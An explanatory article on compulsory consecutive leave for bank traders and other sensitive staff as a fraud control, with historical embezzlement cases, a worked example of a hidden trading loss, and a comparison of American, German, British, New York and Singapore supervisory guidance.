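# Mandatory consecutive leave for traders and other sensitive staff

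## What compulsory leave is and how banks came to require it

Block leave is a compulsory, unbroken period away from one's duties, usually two weeks a year. Employers, mainly banks, impose it as a check against fraud. The employee can be on holiday or at a conference, as long as a colleague does their daily work and they take no part in it. The idea is that some thefts and losses will come to light when the person hiding them can't keep covering them up.

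Compulsory leave applies to staff in sensitive positions, meaning those who can execute transactions, sign for the firm or change its records, or can get others to do so. A branch manager who never touches a ledger but can pressure the clerk who does is therefore in a sensitive position. New York State's banking department used similar criteria in a letter to banks quoted by the newspaper Newsday. It wanted staff to take at least two consecutive weeks of vacation or other leave each year if they engaged in transactions, could alter the official records, or had the influence to make such things happen. It also strongly recommended that banks include all traders.

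Oklahoma requires less time away, but from more people. *Vacations* (Zavoina, 2021), written for the Oklahoma Bankers Association, explains the state's rule. Every officer and employee, once eligible for vacation, must be away for five consecutive banking days each year while other staff do their work. A bank can excuse someone only if the insurer that covers it against employee theft has agreed to exceptions in writing and the board has approved that person individually. Weekends and holidays do not count, because a problem can surface only on a day when the bank is processing transactions. If a winter storm closes the bank for two of the five days, Zavoina suggests that the bank consider extending the leave.

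Being away, in this sense, means doing none of one's job, which is a stricter test than being on holiday. A finance chief who spends five business days travelling to and attending a conference meets the Oklahoma rule, provided she does none of her job from there. An employee at home who emails a colleague to leave an account unbalanced until Monday defeats the rule, so Zavoina suggests that banks consider suspending the absent person's log-on. The checklist in Bankers' Hotline's *Vacation Policies & Procedures* (1997) is longer: collecting the keys, blocking the computer account, changing the password before the employee returns, allowing the employee into restricted work areas only with an escort, and using the time to audit the work. The audit adds a deliberate search for discrepancies, which a stand-in might otherwise find only by chance while doing the job.

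### A theft that needs looking after

The textbook case is a fraud that accountants call lapping. Seifert (1960) described it to company controllers in *Recent Increase in Defalcations and Embezzlements*. In an invented example, a bank clerk pockets $500 that customer A pays in on Monday and doesn't record it, so A's account is $500 short. On Wednesday customer B pays in $500, and the clerk credits it to A, which corrects A's balance but leaves B's short. On Friday the clerk credits customer C's $500 to B. The bank is short $500 the whole time, but no customer's account stays short long enough for the customer to complain.

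Suppose the clerk goes on leave on Thursday evening. On Friday the stand-in takes C's money and credits it to C, so B's account stays short. When B eventually asks for a balance or tries to make a withdrawal, the stand-in has no cover story ready. A concealed scheme's upkeep is the set of repeated acts that keep it hidden, such as the clerk's crediting of each new deposit to the previous customer. Block leave is meant to keep the person who does the upkeep away long enough for some of it to fall due.

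Whether compulsory leave exposes a fraud depends on how often the fraud needs upkeep and on whether another person or a system can do it while the employee is away. Zavoina describes a long-serving employee of a New York bank whom prosecutors charged in 2021 with stealing about $1.7 million over some twelve years. According to the complaint, she kept money that borrowers had paid to clear their loans, extended the loans' maturity dates so that they still looked unpaid, and created fictitious loans to pay off the old ones when the extended dates arrived. Such a scheme needs attention only when a loan comes due, perhaps months apart. An absence through illness led to its discovery. The bank took money from a customer's deposit to cover an overdue loan, and the customer objected that the loan had been paid off in 2019. A two-week holiday in a month when no loan was due might not have exposed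 the scheme.

A computer program can also keep a fraud hidden. Joseph Wells, who founded the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, described one case in the Journal of Accountancy's *Lapping It Up* (2002). The chief programmer of a financial institution in New Orleans took $15,000 from a customer's account. The bank printed statements for different customers on different days of the month, so he wrote a program that moved the shortage from one account to another on a fixed schedule, before each statement was printed. He kept taking money until the shortage reached $150,000, spread over thousands of accounts. The scheme collapsed after about nine months because he had forgotten that February has 28 days. Two weeks' leave would probably have done little to expose it, since the program ran whether or not he was at work. Wells concludes that lapping grows until the perpetrator makes a mistake,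 but a bank that waits for the mistake loses more money in the meantime.

### The same problem on a trading floor

A trader's book is the set of positions that trader is responsible for, meaning the bonds, currencies or contracts that the bank holds or owes because of the trader's deals. The traders and salespeople who make the deals are called the front office. The back office records the deals, checks them and makes sure the money moves. One of its checks is confirmation, in which the counterparty (the firm on the other side) agrees that a trade exists and what its terms are. The trade is completed later at settlement, when the two sides exchange money and securities.

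A fictitious trade is one entered in the firm's systems that no counterparty has agreed to. Suppose a trader has lost $10 million on bonds. She enters a fictitious trade that shows a $10 million gain, so her book appears to have broken even. She would be discovered when the back office asked the supposed counterparty to confirm the trade, or when no money arrived on settlement day. Before either can happen, she cancels the trade and enters another with a later date, and she keeps doing this as each new trade comes due. The shortage moves from trade to trade, much as the clerk's moved from customer to customer. If she is away when a confirmation falls due, the back office sends the request and learns that the counterparty never agreed to the trade.

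Separating the front office from the back office is a safeguard, but it fails when one person can work in both or when the thief works in the back office. Seifert described a former vice-president of a large Wall Street brokerage who was arrested in March 1960 on a charge of stealing $170,000 over five years. He ran the back office and had designed its accounting system. By Seifert's account, he came in at 5:30 on Sunday mornings, when the office was empty, and punched cards that moved the firm's interest income into his own and his wife's accounts.

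### From tellers to traders

Clerks who never leave their desks have long aroused suspicion. According to a newspaper item headed *Must Take Vacation*, bank staff in New Haven, Connecticut, learned that they would have to take an annual vacation and go out for lunch. A local teller had just confessed to hiding an embezzlement for years by doing neither.

The evidence that a prepared thief can take a vacation without being caught is equally old. In October 1900 the First National Bank of New York discovered that a teller, C. L. Alvord, was $690,000 short. He usually hid the gap by taking cheques and similar items from the morning's mail and counting them with the previous day's, so he had to be there each morning. But Kane reports in *Defalcations In The First National Bank Of New York* that Alvord once took two weeks' vacation after covering the gap with false charges to the accounts of out-of-town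 customers. He reversed the charges on his return, before the monthly statements went out. His routine was upset when an examiner arrived a month earlier than usual, and a figure Alvord altered that day made a bank officer suspicious. Kane thought the remedy was job rotation, which gives the work to a successor for good or for a long period. Alvord's successor would still have been in the post when the monthly statements went out.

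Supervisors were calling for compulsory leave by the early 1950s. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits in American banks, had a direct interest in embezzlement. Of the 22 banks that had needed its money since the start of 1946, 19 had got into trouble through defalcations, or thefts by people entrusted with the funds. Cook (1953), an FDIC director, gave these figures to a conference of bank auditors in April 1953 in *Bankers Are Meeting the Challenge*, and put compulsory vacations for all employees first on a list of fundamental safeguards. Some of the offenders had taken no vacation for years, and in many cases their banks had complimented them on their devotion. At one bank that had recently made vacations compulsory, an officer who believed his manipulations were well hidden went to Canada for ten days. While he was away, a depositor whom the bank had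 not seen for a long time came in to make a withdrawal. The ledger sheet was missing, and the officer turned out to be about $80,000 short.

How often did absence expose a thief? The FDIC's head of research had tried to count the year before. Cramer (1952), in *Bank Defalcations*, went through the 608 criminal reports that federal banking agencies made in 1951 and sorted them by how the offence came to light:

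| How the defalcation came to light | Reports |
|---|---|
| Routine work at the bank | 266 |
| An examination of the bank | 169 |
| A customer or another bank | 54 |
| An audit or verification | 21 |
| A special check by bank staff | 20 |
| The person's absence, whether through vacation, illness, suicide or another cause | 19 |
| A voluntary confession | 10 |
| An inquiry by postal inspectors | 3 |
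| No method given | 46 |

Nineteen is about 3 per cent. Among roughly 100 business frauds of all kinds, Seifert counted two that surfaced during the offender's enforced absence from work. These small shares are weak evidence of how well compulsory leave works. Cramer put suicides and vacations in one category, and warned that many reports gave hardly any detail on discovery. Absences may also have helped expose frauds he put in other categories. One teller's theft of more than $10,000 came out because a depositor wrote in to transfer her savings while the teller happened to be on vacation. Absences also cannot expose fraud at a bank whose staff are never away.

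In Cramer's largest case, however, time off did not expose the fraud. For at least four years, an assistant head bookkeeper held back cheques that would have overdrawn certain customers' accounts, and the shortage passed two million dollars. Whenever he took time off, another bookkeeper kept the deception going. The scheme came to light only when an accountant for one of the customers noticed that the dates on some cheques did not match.

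Through the 1960s accountants repeated the advice and complained that banks ignored it. Seifert told controllers that good management requires regular vacations and rotation, so that employees see one another's work. He cited Minnie Mangum, who took $3 million from a building and loan association in Norfolk over 22 years and never had a vacation. Westover and Carroll (1961), in *Bank Defalcations*, listed annual vacations among the basic controls that bankers knew well and "repeatedly neglected". They put reported defalcations at 270 in 1946 and 1,771 in fiscal year 1959. Better detection may explain part of that rise, as Cook had already argued about the increase up to 1952.

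By 1985 at least one state, California, expected bank staff to take two consecutive weeks of vacation. In June of that year, Matsunaga (1985) explained the state banking department's position in *Two-Week Absence Policy*, a reply to a bank that had asked about it. She conceded that no state statute or regulation explicitly required the two weeks, but wrote that the department considered them a matter of safe and sound banking practice. Examiners had instructions to list violations in their reports, and a violation could lead to regulatory action. Her reason, which did not mention traders, was that a sizeable embezzlement usually requires "the constant presence of the embezzler", who has to manipulate records and field customers' questions. She added that the benefit might be lost if nobody else took over the absent person's duties.

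Compulsory leave, originally meant for staff who handled customers' deposits, was extended in the mid-1990s to traders, who could lose the bank's own money and hide the losses. In 1995 the FDIC issued guidance that endorsed, but did not require, an uninterrupted absence of at least two weeks for active officers and employees. Zavoina notes that if a bank had a different policy, examiners were to encourage its board to review and approve the policy and its exceptions every year. That same year Daiwa Bank disclosed that a bond trader in New York had hidden enormous losses for over a decade. In December 1996 the Federal Reserve issued its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions*. In a suggested covering letter, it linked the reminder to recent "significant trading losses caused by illegal activities".

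People disagree about how such a rule should work, and their views fall into three groups. Some want everyone in a sensitive position to be away for a fixed two weeks, with few exceptions. Others would let the firm choose the length and form of the absence, or accept a compensating control, which is a different safeguard used instead of block leave. One such control is the desk holiday, in which the trader stays at work but a colleague marks and values the book. A third group favours unannounced leave, whose date the employee does not know in advance. Cook came close to this view in 1953 when he said that rotation should follow no fixed schedule: "Its value lies in the element of surprise."

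Much of the disagreement is about two questions. The first is whether a person usually has to be present to hide losses. Matsunaga thought so, but Alvord arranged his concealment before he left and the New Orleans programmer left his to a computer. The second is whether a bank can cut someone on leave off from work, when they may still have a telephone, a working password or, like Cramer's bookkeeper, a friend at the next desk.

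## The case for a fixed two-week absence

American bank supervisors hold that most frauds need the wrongdoer to be present, and that a bank can keep an employee away from the work if it blocks the obvious ways of getting back to it. The Federal Reserve set this out in letter SR 96-37 on 20 December 1996. It sent the letter to the head of supervision at each regional Reserve Bank, to be forwarded to every domestic and foreign banking organisation they supervised. Stephen Schemering, the deputy director of banking supervision who signed the letter, called a two-week absence one of the basic tenets of internal control. He mentioned the recent trading losses but did not name the banks that had suffered them.

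In the detailed guidance attached to the letter, the Federal Reserve told banks not to rely on any single control, so it did not treat a required absence as enough by itself. It added that fraud is easier at banks that don't separate or rotate duties.

### What the Federal Reserve asks of a bank

A bank starts by working out which of its posts are sensitive, and it should consider every employee. The Federal Reserve singles out trading and wire transfers, especially people in those areas who also reconcile accounts, which means comparing the bank's own records with someone else's and explaining any difference. A payments clerk who sends $50,000 to a friend and also reconciles the account can explain away the difference she created.

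Everyone on the resulting list should then be away for at least two weeks in a row, through vacation, other leave, a temporary move to different work or a mixture of these. The Federal Reserve's *Suggested Transmittal Letter* (1996), a draft for the Reserve Banks to send to chief executives, allows for "few exceptions". The detailed guidance is a little softer, suggesting that smaller banks might rotate staff continuously instead, to avoid unduly burdening the bank or its employees.

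Two weeks is a minimum. The Federal Reserve added that the employee should always be away long enough for all pending transactions to clear and for someone independent to monitor the transactions that the employee normally starts or processes. A bank that took this literally would keep a payments clerk away for three weeks if one of her payments took three weeks to go through. This gives a colleague time to see whether everything the employee had under way goes through.

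Some people keep working while they are on leave, so the Federal Reserve tells banks to cut off remote access to systems and records during the absence, and says that the policy will not be effective otherwise. John Rusnak, a currency trader in Baltimore who hid large losses, traded while on vacation. Someone without remote access can still telephone the office, so the bank must also forbid colleagues to act on instructions from the absent person. That works with honest colleagues, but it would not have stopped the bookkeeper in Cramer's largest case, whose accomplice did not need instructions.

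The Federal Reserve considers it most important that another employee do the absent person's daily work. If the work waits, the employee returns and handles any customer complaints personally, two weeks late. Matsunaga had given the same warning in California eleven years earlier.

Zavoina describes a case in which a stand-in exposed a loss. A woman who had worked for more than 20 years at a bank a block away from his own rarely took a day off. She handled payments to car dealers, which passed through large suspense accounts, where a bank holds items it has not yet matched. When a colleague found a discrepancy in those accounts, the colleague accepted her explanation. During one of her rare vacations, the employee filling in asked similar questions, got no good answers, and found that well over $100,000 was missing. Zavoina tells the story from local knowledge and gives no date or names,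 so it illustrates how the control should work but cannot show how often it does.

Managers can waive the rule when they have to. They should record each waiver and tell the internal auditors who is exempt and why, which gives the auditors a list of people whose work nobody else has done that year. The bank should give the policy to all employees and keep proof that they received it. Auditors should check that people follow the policy and look for ways around it, such as electronic access during the leave.

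In October 2025 the Federal Reserve revised the detailed guidance to remove references to reputational risk, the danger that a bank will lose business because of a bad reputation. The opening sentence now gives two reasons for internal controls: to safeguard the bank's assets and capital, and to avoid undue legal risk. The revision kept the practical instructions, including the two-week minimum, the block on remote access, the handover of daily work and the paperwork for waivers.

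One reason to fix the rule rather than leave it to managers is that managers are bad at guessing who is stealing. Zavoina notes that a dedicated employee and an employee covering up a theft have many traits in common, and that banks often say the thief was the last person they would have suspected. Managers with discretion would be tempted to excuse the people who never seem to need watching. A trader who seems too valuable to spare for two weeks may be reporting invented profits. If the rule covers everyone in a sensitive position, a manager can send a star trader away without accusing her of anything. It is also easier for an outsider to check a fixed number of days against a leave calendar than to dispute a manager's judgement that five days was enough for a particular trader.

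### Guidance, and what examiners do with it

*Why two weeks*, from the bankers' advice site BankersOnline, reports that there is no law or Federal Reserve regulation about vacations, only SR 96-37. The site's editors were answering a reader who wanted to know where to find the two-week requirement. They asked a contact at the Federal Reserve, who checked with his legal department and his audit officer.

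The guidance gets whatever force it has from examiners, who inspect banks, report on them and rate them. The Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Examination Manual* (2021) gives examiners considerable discretion. Its section on banks and holding companies with less than $100 billion in assets says that the points it lists for assessing risk management are "not a checklist of requirements". But the section also warns that serious lapses in internal control, such as a failure to separate duties, may justify formal enforcement action. A bank without a leave policy probably faces little risk of such action if its other controls are sound, but the risk is greater if one person trades, settles and never goes on vacation.

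The FDIC gives its examiners more specific instructions. According to Zavoina, the FDIC recommends a two-week policy in the March 2015 edition of its examination manual, and examiners are to discuss the lack of one with the bank's management. If they find significant deficiencies in the policy or compensating controls, they should raise them in the examination report and reflect them in the bank's management rating. Zavoina understands that little else happens when the bank's other controls are strong.

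National banks have a different supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Its internal controls manual includes a question about whether the bank has unannounced rotation of duties or vacation rules that ensure at least two weeks' absence. A bank can therefore satisfy the examiner without a fixed rule. Zavoina worked at a national bank for over 20 years, and the matter was never an issue in any of its examinations.

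State supervisors vary too. New York issued its own guidance in 1996, the same year as the Federal Reserve, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2022). Oklahoma's rule, unlike the others, is binding, but it requires only five days. Most supervisors who ask for two weeks recommend it rather than require it.

### A missed confirmation, day by day

The invented trader with the hidden $10 million loss illustrates what the supervisors have in mind. Suppose her fictitious trade is a currency forward, a contract to exchange two currencies on a date some months away at a price agreed today. She has entered it as a deal with a regional bank that knows nothing about it. Her own bank's back office asks counterparties to confirm forwards on the third business day after the trade. So every second day she cancels the fictitious trade, blaming a typing error, and enters a new one, and the back office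 never asks for confirmation.

On Friday, her last day before two weeks' leave, she cancels the old trade and enters a new one. The bank blocks her log-on that evening.

On Monday the stand-in takes over the book, which looks healthy. On Tuesday the trader would normally have replaced the fictitious trade. The stand-in does not know it needs replacing, so he leaves it alone.

On Wednesday the back office asks the regional bank to confirm the trade. The regional bank replies on Thursday that it has no such trade, and the back office passes the query to the trading desk. If the trader had been there, she would have apologised for picking the wrong name from a list, cancelled the trade and entered another. Her stand-in instead assumes that the deal is genuine and that someone has muddled the details. He spends Friday going through telephone recordings and messages to find out what the parties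 agreed, but finds nothing.

The trader rings him that afternoon, says it is just a typing error and asks him to cancel the trade for her. Situations like this are why the Federal Reserve wrote its ban on carrying out an absent colleague's instructions. He declines and goes to the head of the desk.

On the second Monday, the bank's risk staff remove the trade from the book, and the $10 million loss appears. They spend the rest of the week, before the trader is due back the following Monday, contacting the counterparty to every other open trade. They also discover that she has cancelled and re-entered trades with the same bank dozens of times.

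The leave led to discovery only because the back office sent the request and would not let the query wait for the trader's return, and because the stand-in refused her reasonable-sounding request to cancel the trade. If he had cancelled it, the loss would have shown up in the book at once, and she would have had to talk him into entering a replacement. If the back office had waited, she could have come back, apologised and carried on.

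### Germany's ten trading days

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, has a similar rule for banks, but it centres on who is responsible for a trader's positions. Under BaFin's *MaRisk* (2026), the version of its risk-management circular dated 30 June 2026, a bank must transfer that responsibility to another employee for at least ten consecutive trading days every year. During that time, the bank must ensure the absent trader cannot access the positions. How far a bank has to go depends on the nature, scale and complexity of its trading.

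BaFin counts trading days, so public holidays do not count toward the required leave. A New York trader who is away from 21 December 2026 to 1 January 2027 is gone for two weeks but misses only eight trading days, because the markets close for Christmas and New Year's Day. That might satisfy an American examiner, but eight trading days would be too few in Germany. Oklahoma avoids the problem similarly by counting banking days.

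The German rule requires a ten-day handover only for traders, whereas the Federal Reserve also wants payments staff and anyone else in a sensitive position to be away. But the German rule requires the handover itself, which the Federal Reserve treats as the most important part of the exercise. A German bank that sent a trader on leave without handing the book to someone else would not comply.

The circular is not a statute either. BaFin's *Alle Änderungen gegenüber der Fassung vom 20.12.2005* (2007), which compares two earlier versions, explains that the circular is based on section 25a of the German Banking Act. The circular fills in the detail of that section, so a German bank that ignores the handover has to explain how it is meeting a duty under the Act. BaFin's wording is also firmer than the Federal Reserve's, since BaFin writes that a bank "must" arrange the handover, while the Federal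 Reserve writes that two weeks "would be expected".

BaFin's other rules for trading would help the stand-in in the example. Banks must generally record traders' business calls on telephone trades and keep the recordings for at least three months, so he could search them. Traders can enter deals only under their own identification and cannot change the time the system logs for an entry. The back office must confirm trades promptly, receive the counterparty's reply directly and chase a missing reply at once. It must also pay particular attention to whether cancellations and corrections cluster around certain employees or trades. A back office that did this well might have noticed the trader's habit of cancelling every second day long before she went on leave.

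BaFin allows one exception, in which two firms with a framework agreement decide in advance that silence after a certain deadline counts as confirmation. If the regional bank had such an agreement and its clerk set the puzzling request aside, the fictitious trade would count as confirmed, and no query would reach the stand-in however long the trader stayed away.

Working from home also makes the ban on access harder to enforce than it was in 1996. BaFin lets traders deal from home under a bank's internal rules, as long as the home workstation is at an agreed location and meets broadly the same security standards as the trading floor. A trader with that arrangement has the equipment to keep trading during her leave, so the bank has to switch it off.

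Not every German trader is subject to the handover. BaFin's *WpI MaRisk* (2026), issued in August, is a separate circular for securities firms. Its section on trading requires these firms to separate trading from settlement and control, and to have a unit outside trading take the lead in resolving discrepancies, but it doesn't require a ten-day handover. BaFin evidently thinks the rule is worth imposing on banks, but was willing to omit it from the trading rules for firms that often do similar work.

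### Why two weeks?

The Federal Reserve gave no data for its choice of two weeks in SR 96-37 or its attachments. Matsunaga gave none in 1985, when California already used the figure for all bank staff. Zavoina writes that five days is often enough to expose a fraud, and that banks often treat five as adequate because of staffing, but he gives no figures either. The two-week figure looks like a convention that supervisors inherited from the days of tellers and ledgers and applied to traders.

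The length of the leave should depend on how often a fraudulent scheme needs upkeep. Suppose that a scheme needs upkeep every *n* trading days, and that the employee does it just before leaving. If the leave lasts *L* trading days, the next upkeep falls due during it only if *n* is no greater than *L*. The trader in the example had to act before the third day, so a week was enough to expose her. The New York bank employee whose invented loans came due months apart could have taken a month off without missing any upkeep. Moving from a one-week rule to a two-week rule therefore adds only the schemes that need upkeep every six to ten trading days. Supervisors have not published how many frauds fall within that range.

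Settlement times suggest that the band is nearly empty, at least for ordinary shares and bonds. In 1996, buyers and sellers of most American securities exchanged money and securities three business days after a trade. Since May 2024 they have done so after one. If the absence is meant to let pending transactions clear, as the Federal Reserve says, a few days would be enough for a trader who deals only in these securities. A week would have been enough even in 1996, when Schemering signed the letter.

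Defenders of the two weeks can reply that many trades take far longer to settle, but that argument would justify a much longer absence. A currency forward agreed in January may not settle until July, and a trader who deals in forwards always has something pending. A bank that waited for every forward to settle would have to keep the trader away for six months, and no supervisor asks for that. For long-dated trades, the useful check is confirmation, which comes at the start. In Germany, the back office has to chase a missing confirmation at once, so the first awkward query should arrive within days. If the trader has forged the confirmation, she may not need to do anything more to hide the trade until July, and ten trading days will usually pass without incident.

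Month-end checks are a better argument for a long absence, though not for one of exactly two weeks. Some discrepancies surface only when accountants close the books for the month or customers receive their statements. A 14-day absence at a random point in the year includes a given monthly check a little less than half the time. An employee who chooses the dates can avoid the check every time, as Alvord did. A bank can be certain of covering a monthly check only if it keeps the person away for a month or chooses the dates itself. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve does not ask banks to time the leave in this way, although doing so would cost them little.

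The most persuasive reason for a second week is that people take time to uncover a problem. In the example, the query reached the stand-in on Thursday, and he spent Friday looking for a deal that did not exist. Under a five-day rule, the trader would have been back at her desk on Monday morning, ready to apologise, before the risk staff had taken the trade out of the book. The Federal Reserve's condition allows for this, since it calls for enough time for independent monitoring as well as for transactions to clear. A stand-in who is new to the book may need most of the first week to learn what normal activity looks like.

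That argument supports an absence longer than the time a transaction takes to clear, and two weeks is reasonable for many jobs, but not all. A trader in government bonds, whose deals settle the next day, may be away for longer than necessary. A loan officer whose fictitious loans run for six months will be back long before the first one is due.

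## The case for leaving the length and form to the firm

A government bond trader and a loan officer would hide losses on different timetables, so no single number of days suits both. People who favour discretion would therefore have supervisors state the aim, that nobody should run a sensitive position all year without someone else seeing the work, and let each firm decide how to achieve it. A bank knows which of its trades settle tomorrow, which settle in six months, and who can stand in. A dealing room with 40 currency traders can spare one for a fortnight more easily than a small-town bank can spare the only person who sends its wire transfers.

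Some regulators have also worried that a fixed rule gives a careless bank something to hide behind. Britain's regulator took that view in 2008.

### Britain after Société Générale

On 24 January 2008 the French bank Société Générale announced that a trader had cost it billions of euros. Over the next few weeks the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated British finance, spoke informally to about 50 of the largest trading banks in London. It already regarded two consecutive weeks of holiday as best practice for traders, but according to The Independent's *Trading security* (2008), it had not called for a rule. It thought that too many regulations would let banks take a "box ticking approach" and defend themselves by pointing to their compliance if a scandal broke. It preferred to set principles and hold senior managers to them.

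Suppose a rule requires ten days' leave. A bank sends a trader away for ten days, nobody examines the book closely, and two years later a large loss emerges. The bank can produce its leave calendar and say that it did what the regulator asked. If the regulator had set only a principle, the bank would have to explain why its managers thought their checks were good enough. The FSA's worry applies mostly to rules that only count days, and less to a rule like Germany's, which also requires the bank to hand the book to someone else.

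In March the FSA published its advice in issue 25 of Market Watch, its newsletter for trading firms. The FSA summarised the point about leave by asking whether traders "are encouraged to take two-week continuous holidays". The financial technology news site Finextra reported the advice as "encouraged or required". The difference between "encouraged" and "required" matters a good deal because a trader with something to hide will decline encouragement. Leave was only one of many items in the advice, which also called for banks, for instance, to check passwords and access rights, and to reward front-office managers for good oversight, such as telling senior management about a trader with a lot of cancelled trades.

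Supporters of a strict rule could point to press reports of weak enforcement. The Independent reported in early February that the FSA had concerns about London banks that failed to enforce the two weeks. Gareth Hughes, head of human resources at Royal Bank of Canada in London, told Butcher (2008) that his bank had a two-week rule and that every bank he had worked for had something similar. "But it's also a question of how well it's enforced," he added. So the banks had mostly chosen the length that strict supervisors would have set, but some did not enforce it. A binding rule would not have fixed that by itself, but it would have given examiners a clear reason to ask for the leave records.

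*FSA market watch letter focuses on market abuse controls* reports that the FSA visited firms again later in 2008 and was reassured by their progress. The firms had themselves named mandatory vacation for traders as a possible gap in their controls. This mildly supports the principles approach, but one would expect progress within a year of a famous scandal, and the visits don't show how many traders were taking their two weeks five years later.

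A senior risk manager in London, who spoke to The Independent anonymously, agreed that the two-week absence was a key requirement, but said he would have questioned the head of the trader's desk first, because desk heads are there all day and are best placed to notice something wrong. If those at Société Générale hadn't known, he said, they were "asleep at the wheel". A supervisor who shares that view will care more about who watches the trader for the other 50 weeks than about the two-week absence.

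### What a desk holiday can find

The FSA also suggested desk holidays, in which a colleague values the trader's book for a while. A bank can arrange one without losing a trader in a busy market, and could do so several times a year.

Suppose a trader owns an option (a right to buy or sell something at a fixed price) that is rarely traded. It has no public price, so she values it herself every evening, most recently at $6 million. During her desk holiday, a colleague gets quotes from two brokers and values it at $4 million. This exposes her $2 million of invented profit, even though she was still coming to work.

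A desk holiday would do much less against the hypothetical currency trader with the fictitious forward. Her colleague would value the forward at market rates and get the same figure she did, because she priced the fake trade correctly. She would still be at her desk on Tuesday to cancel the trade, enter a new one and answer any query from the back office.

Butcher, citing a report in the Telegraph, describes a stronger version in which traders switch to colleagues' books. If the bank also blocks each trader's access to the old book, the upkeep of any fraud stops, much as it would if the trader were away on leave. But she still sits a few metres from the person now running her book and can explain away anything odd. The desk holiday therefore works well against false valuations. How well it works against fictitious trades depends on how completely the bank separates the trader from the book,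 and complete separation removes much of the arrangement's convenience.

### What British regulators expect now

In 2013 two regulators replaced the FSA. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks. Outsiders cannot easily tell what they want from a bank on traders' leave. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a standards body that the industry runs and funds, reported in 2025 that regulators in several countries, including Britain, had given individual firms detailed feedback on unauthorised trading but had published little for all firms. A London bank probably learns what its supervisors think of its leave policy mainly from private conversations with them.

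The FMSB tried to fill the gap with *Unauthorised trading frameworks* (2025), a draft statement of good practice issued for comment in July. The draft cites no FCA or PRA rule on leave, which suggests there may be none, though an industry document could have left one out. It also sets no length of leave. It mentions leave only once, in a list of 18 topics that a bank's post-trade checks might cover, such as cancelled trades, late confirmations and disputes over collateral. One topic is suspicious behaviour, with the examples of working out of hours, unusual trading away from the office and "mandatory vacation avoidance".

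The FMSB appears to assume that banks already have some mandatory vacation policy, since a bank can't notice someone avoiding mandatory vacation without one. It focuses on what a bank can learn from a refusal. The draft recommends that banks combine warning signs for each trader where practicable, because separate departments may each see only one. Operations staff might know that a trader cancels a lot of trades, while human resources knows that he has postponed his leave twice. Together these facts justify a closer look at his book, even though neither is alarming alone. The FMSB also suggests that firms consider simulating unauthorised trading to test whether their controls catch it. A bank could use such a test to compare one week's leave with two, although the FMSB does not propose this.

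The FMSB published the final version on 9 October 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *FMSB publishes final statement of good practice on unauthorised trading frameworks* (2025). Alison Higgins of Standard Chartered, who led the working group, said in the FMSB announcement that firms commonly had many of the right components but few dealt with them comprehensively. The statement is not binding. The FMSB expects its members to compare their practices with it and make any changes they think appropriate. It says a firm that doesn't do so should not be presumed to have broken any regulatory duty.

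### New York changes its guidance

New York began with a strict approach. The state's banking department supervised the New York branch of the Japanese bank Daiwa, where a bond trader had admitted to $1.1 billion of losses. In August 1996 the state's banking superintendent, Neil Levin, sent banks the letter that asked for two weeks' leave a year. Staff on leave were to be "off-site and off-line", according to the passages quoted in Newsday. Arndorfer's *Spare change* reported that banks were to record exceptions in writing and not grant them repeatedly to the same person. Levin strongly recommended the leave rather than requiring it, but he added that examiners would review each bank's policy, and many banks probably read that as an instruction.

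The request stood for 26 years. In January 2022 the department's successor, the New York Department of Financial Services, asked the public how the request was working and received 72 comments. Mayer Brown's *Required Absence Guidance Issued by New York Department of Financial Services* (2022) summarises them. Small institutions said they had too few staff to spare anyone for two weeks. Several respondents argued that newer technology made employees easier to monitor. Others wanted to know what counted as a sensitive position or an absence.

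On 15 November 2022 the department replaced the 1996 letter. The new guidance covers New York-chartered banks and credit unions, and the New York-licensed branches and agencies of foreign banks. Each must still have a written absence policy for staff in sensitive positions, but it now decides how long the absence should last. If it chooses less than two weeks for some people, the department expects it to have other safeguards against fraud by them. A bank may keep the old two weeks if it evaluates its internal controls and documents the result.

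The department gave banks less freedom over who is covered. Besides people who can change the bank's records or get others to do so, it recommends including anyone who handles specialised high-risk products and anyone with privileged access to information systems, such as an information technology manager. That would have covered the New Orleans programmer who automated his theft. The department also recommends that the board or one of its committees make the final decision on which positions are sensitive.

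While an employee is on leave, the bank is to keep them out of their usual office space, deactivate their door-access devices, and block their access to the bank's applications. But it can vary these restrictions with the risk of the job. For example, it may let some employees use email and instant messaging while shutting them out of the accounting systems.

That concession looks like the weakest part of the new guidance. One of Levin's reasons for the 1996 rule was that a fraudster has to be around to answer questions from customers and colleagues. An employee with email can do that from a hotel. In the invented example, the trader tried to save her scheme with one telephone call, and an email to the back office on Wednesday might have worked better. Email leaves a record for investigators, but someone has to become suspicious enough to read it. A bank using this freedom cautiously would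 allow email only for people whose work generates few outside queries.

The department also asks boards to check periodically that the policy works. This is sensible but difficult, because a bank that cuts its leave from ten days to five and finds no fraud in the following three years cannot tell whether there was none or five days was too short to expose it.

Federal supervisors did not follow New York. Mayer Brown points out that SR 96-37 still applies to the banks that the Federal Reserve supervises, and suggests that these banks talk to their supervisory contact before adopting a looser policy. The state's change therefore gives the most freedom to institutions that the Federal Reserve does not supervise, such as credit unions.

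### One week instead of two

Singapore asks for less time away than the Federal Reserve does but is stricter about what happens during the leave. *Singapore urges firms to adopt effective internal controls* reported that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed seven days' leave a year in an October 2002 draft. MAS's *Guidelines on Risk Management Practices* (2006) set the minimum at five consecutive business days. A calendar week usually contains five business days, so MAS may have changed only the unit.

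Singapore's leave is for staff who take, manage or control risks, so it covers traders and the people who check them. While away, they may not carry out transactions or any assigned duties, and a covering officer takes over their full authority. A supervisor on leave should not give operational instructions to staff. The Federal Reserve addresses the same danger by telling colleagues not to act on an absent person's instructions. Singapore's version seems more realistic when the absent person is the boss, because a junior trader would find it hard to refuse the boss.

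These guidelines are not compulsory, as *Singapore finalises guidelines* noted of the first final version, and institutions are to apply them in proportion to their risks and business. The regulator consulted on changes to them in 2026. The trade association ASIFMA's *Response to MAS Consultation Paper on Updated Guidelines on Operational Risk Management* (2026) discusses one of these changes, which concerns publishing codes of conduct, not leave. But ASIFMA's broader complaint would fit a leave rule quite well. It argues that if firms of very different size and complexity must all meet the same expectations, some will duplicate controls without becoming much safer. Its members disagree about the remedy. Some asset managers and other non-banks want lighter duties by default, while some banks would rather have one set of expectations for everyone, applied in proportion.

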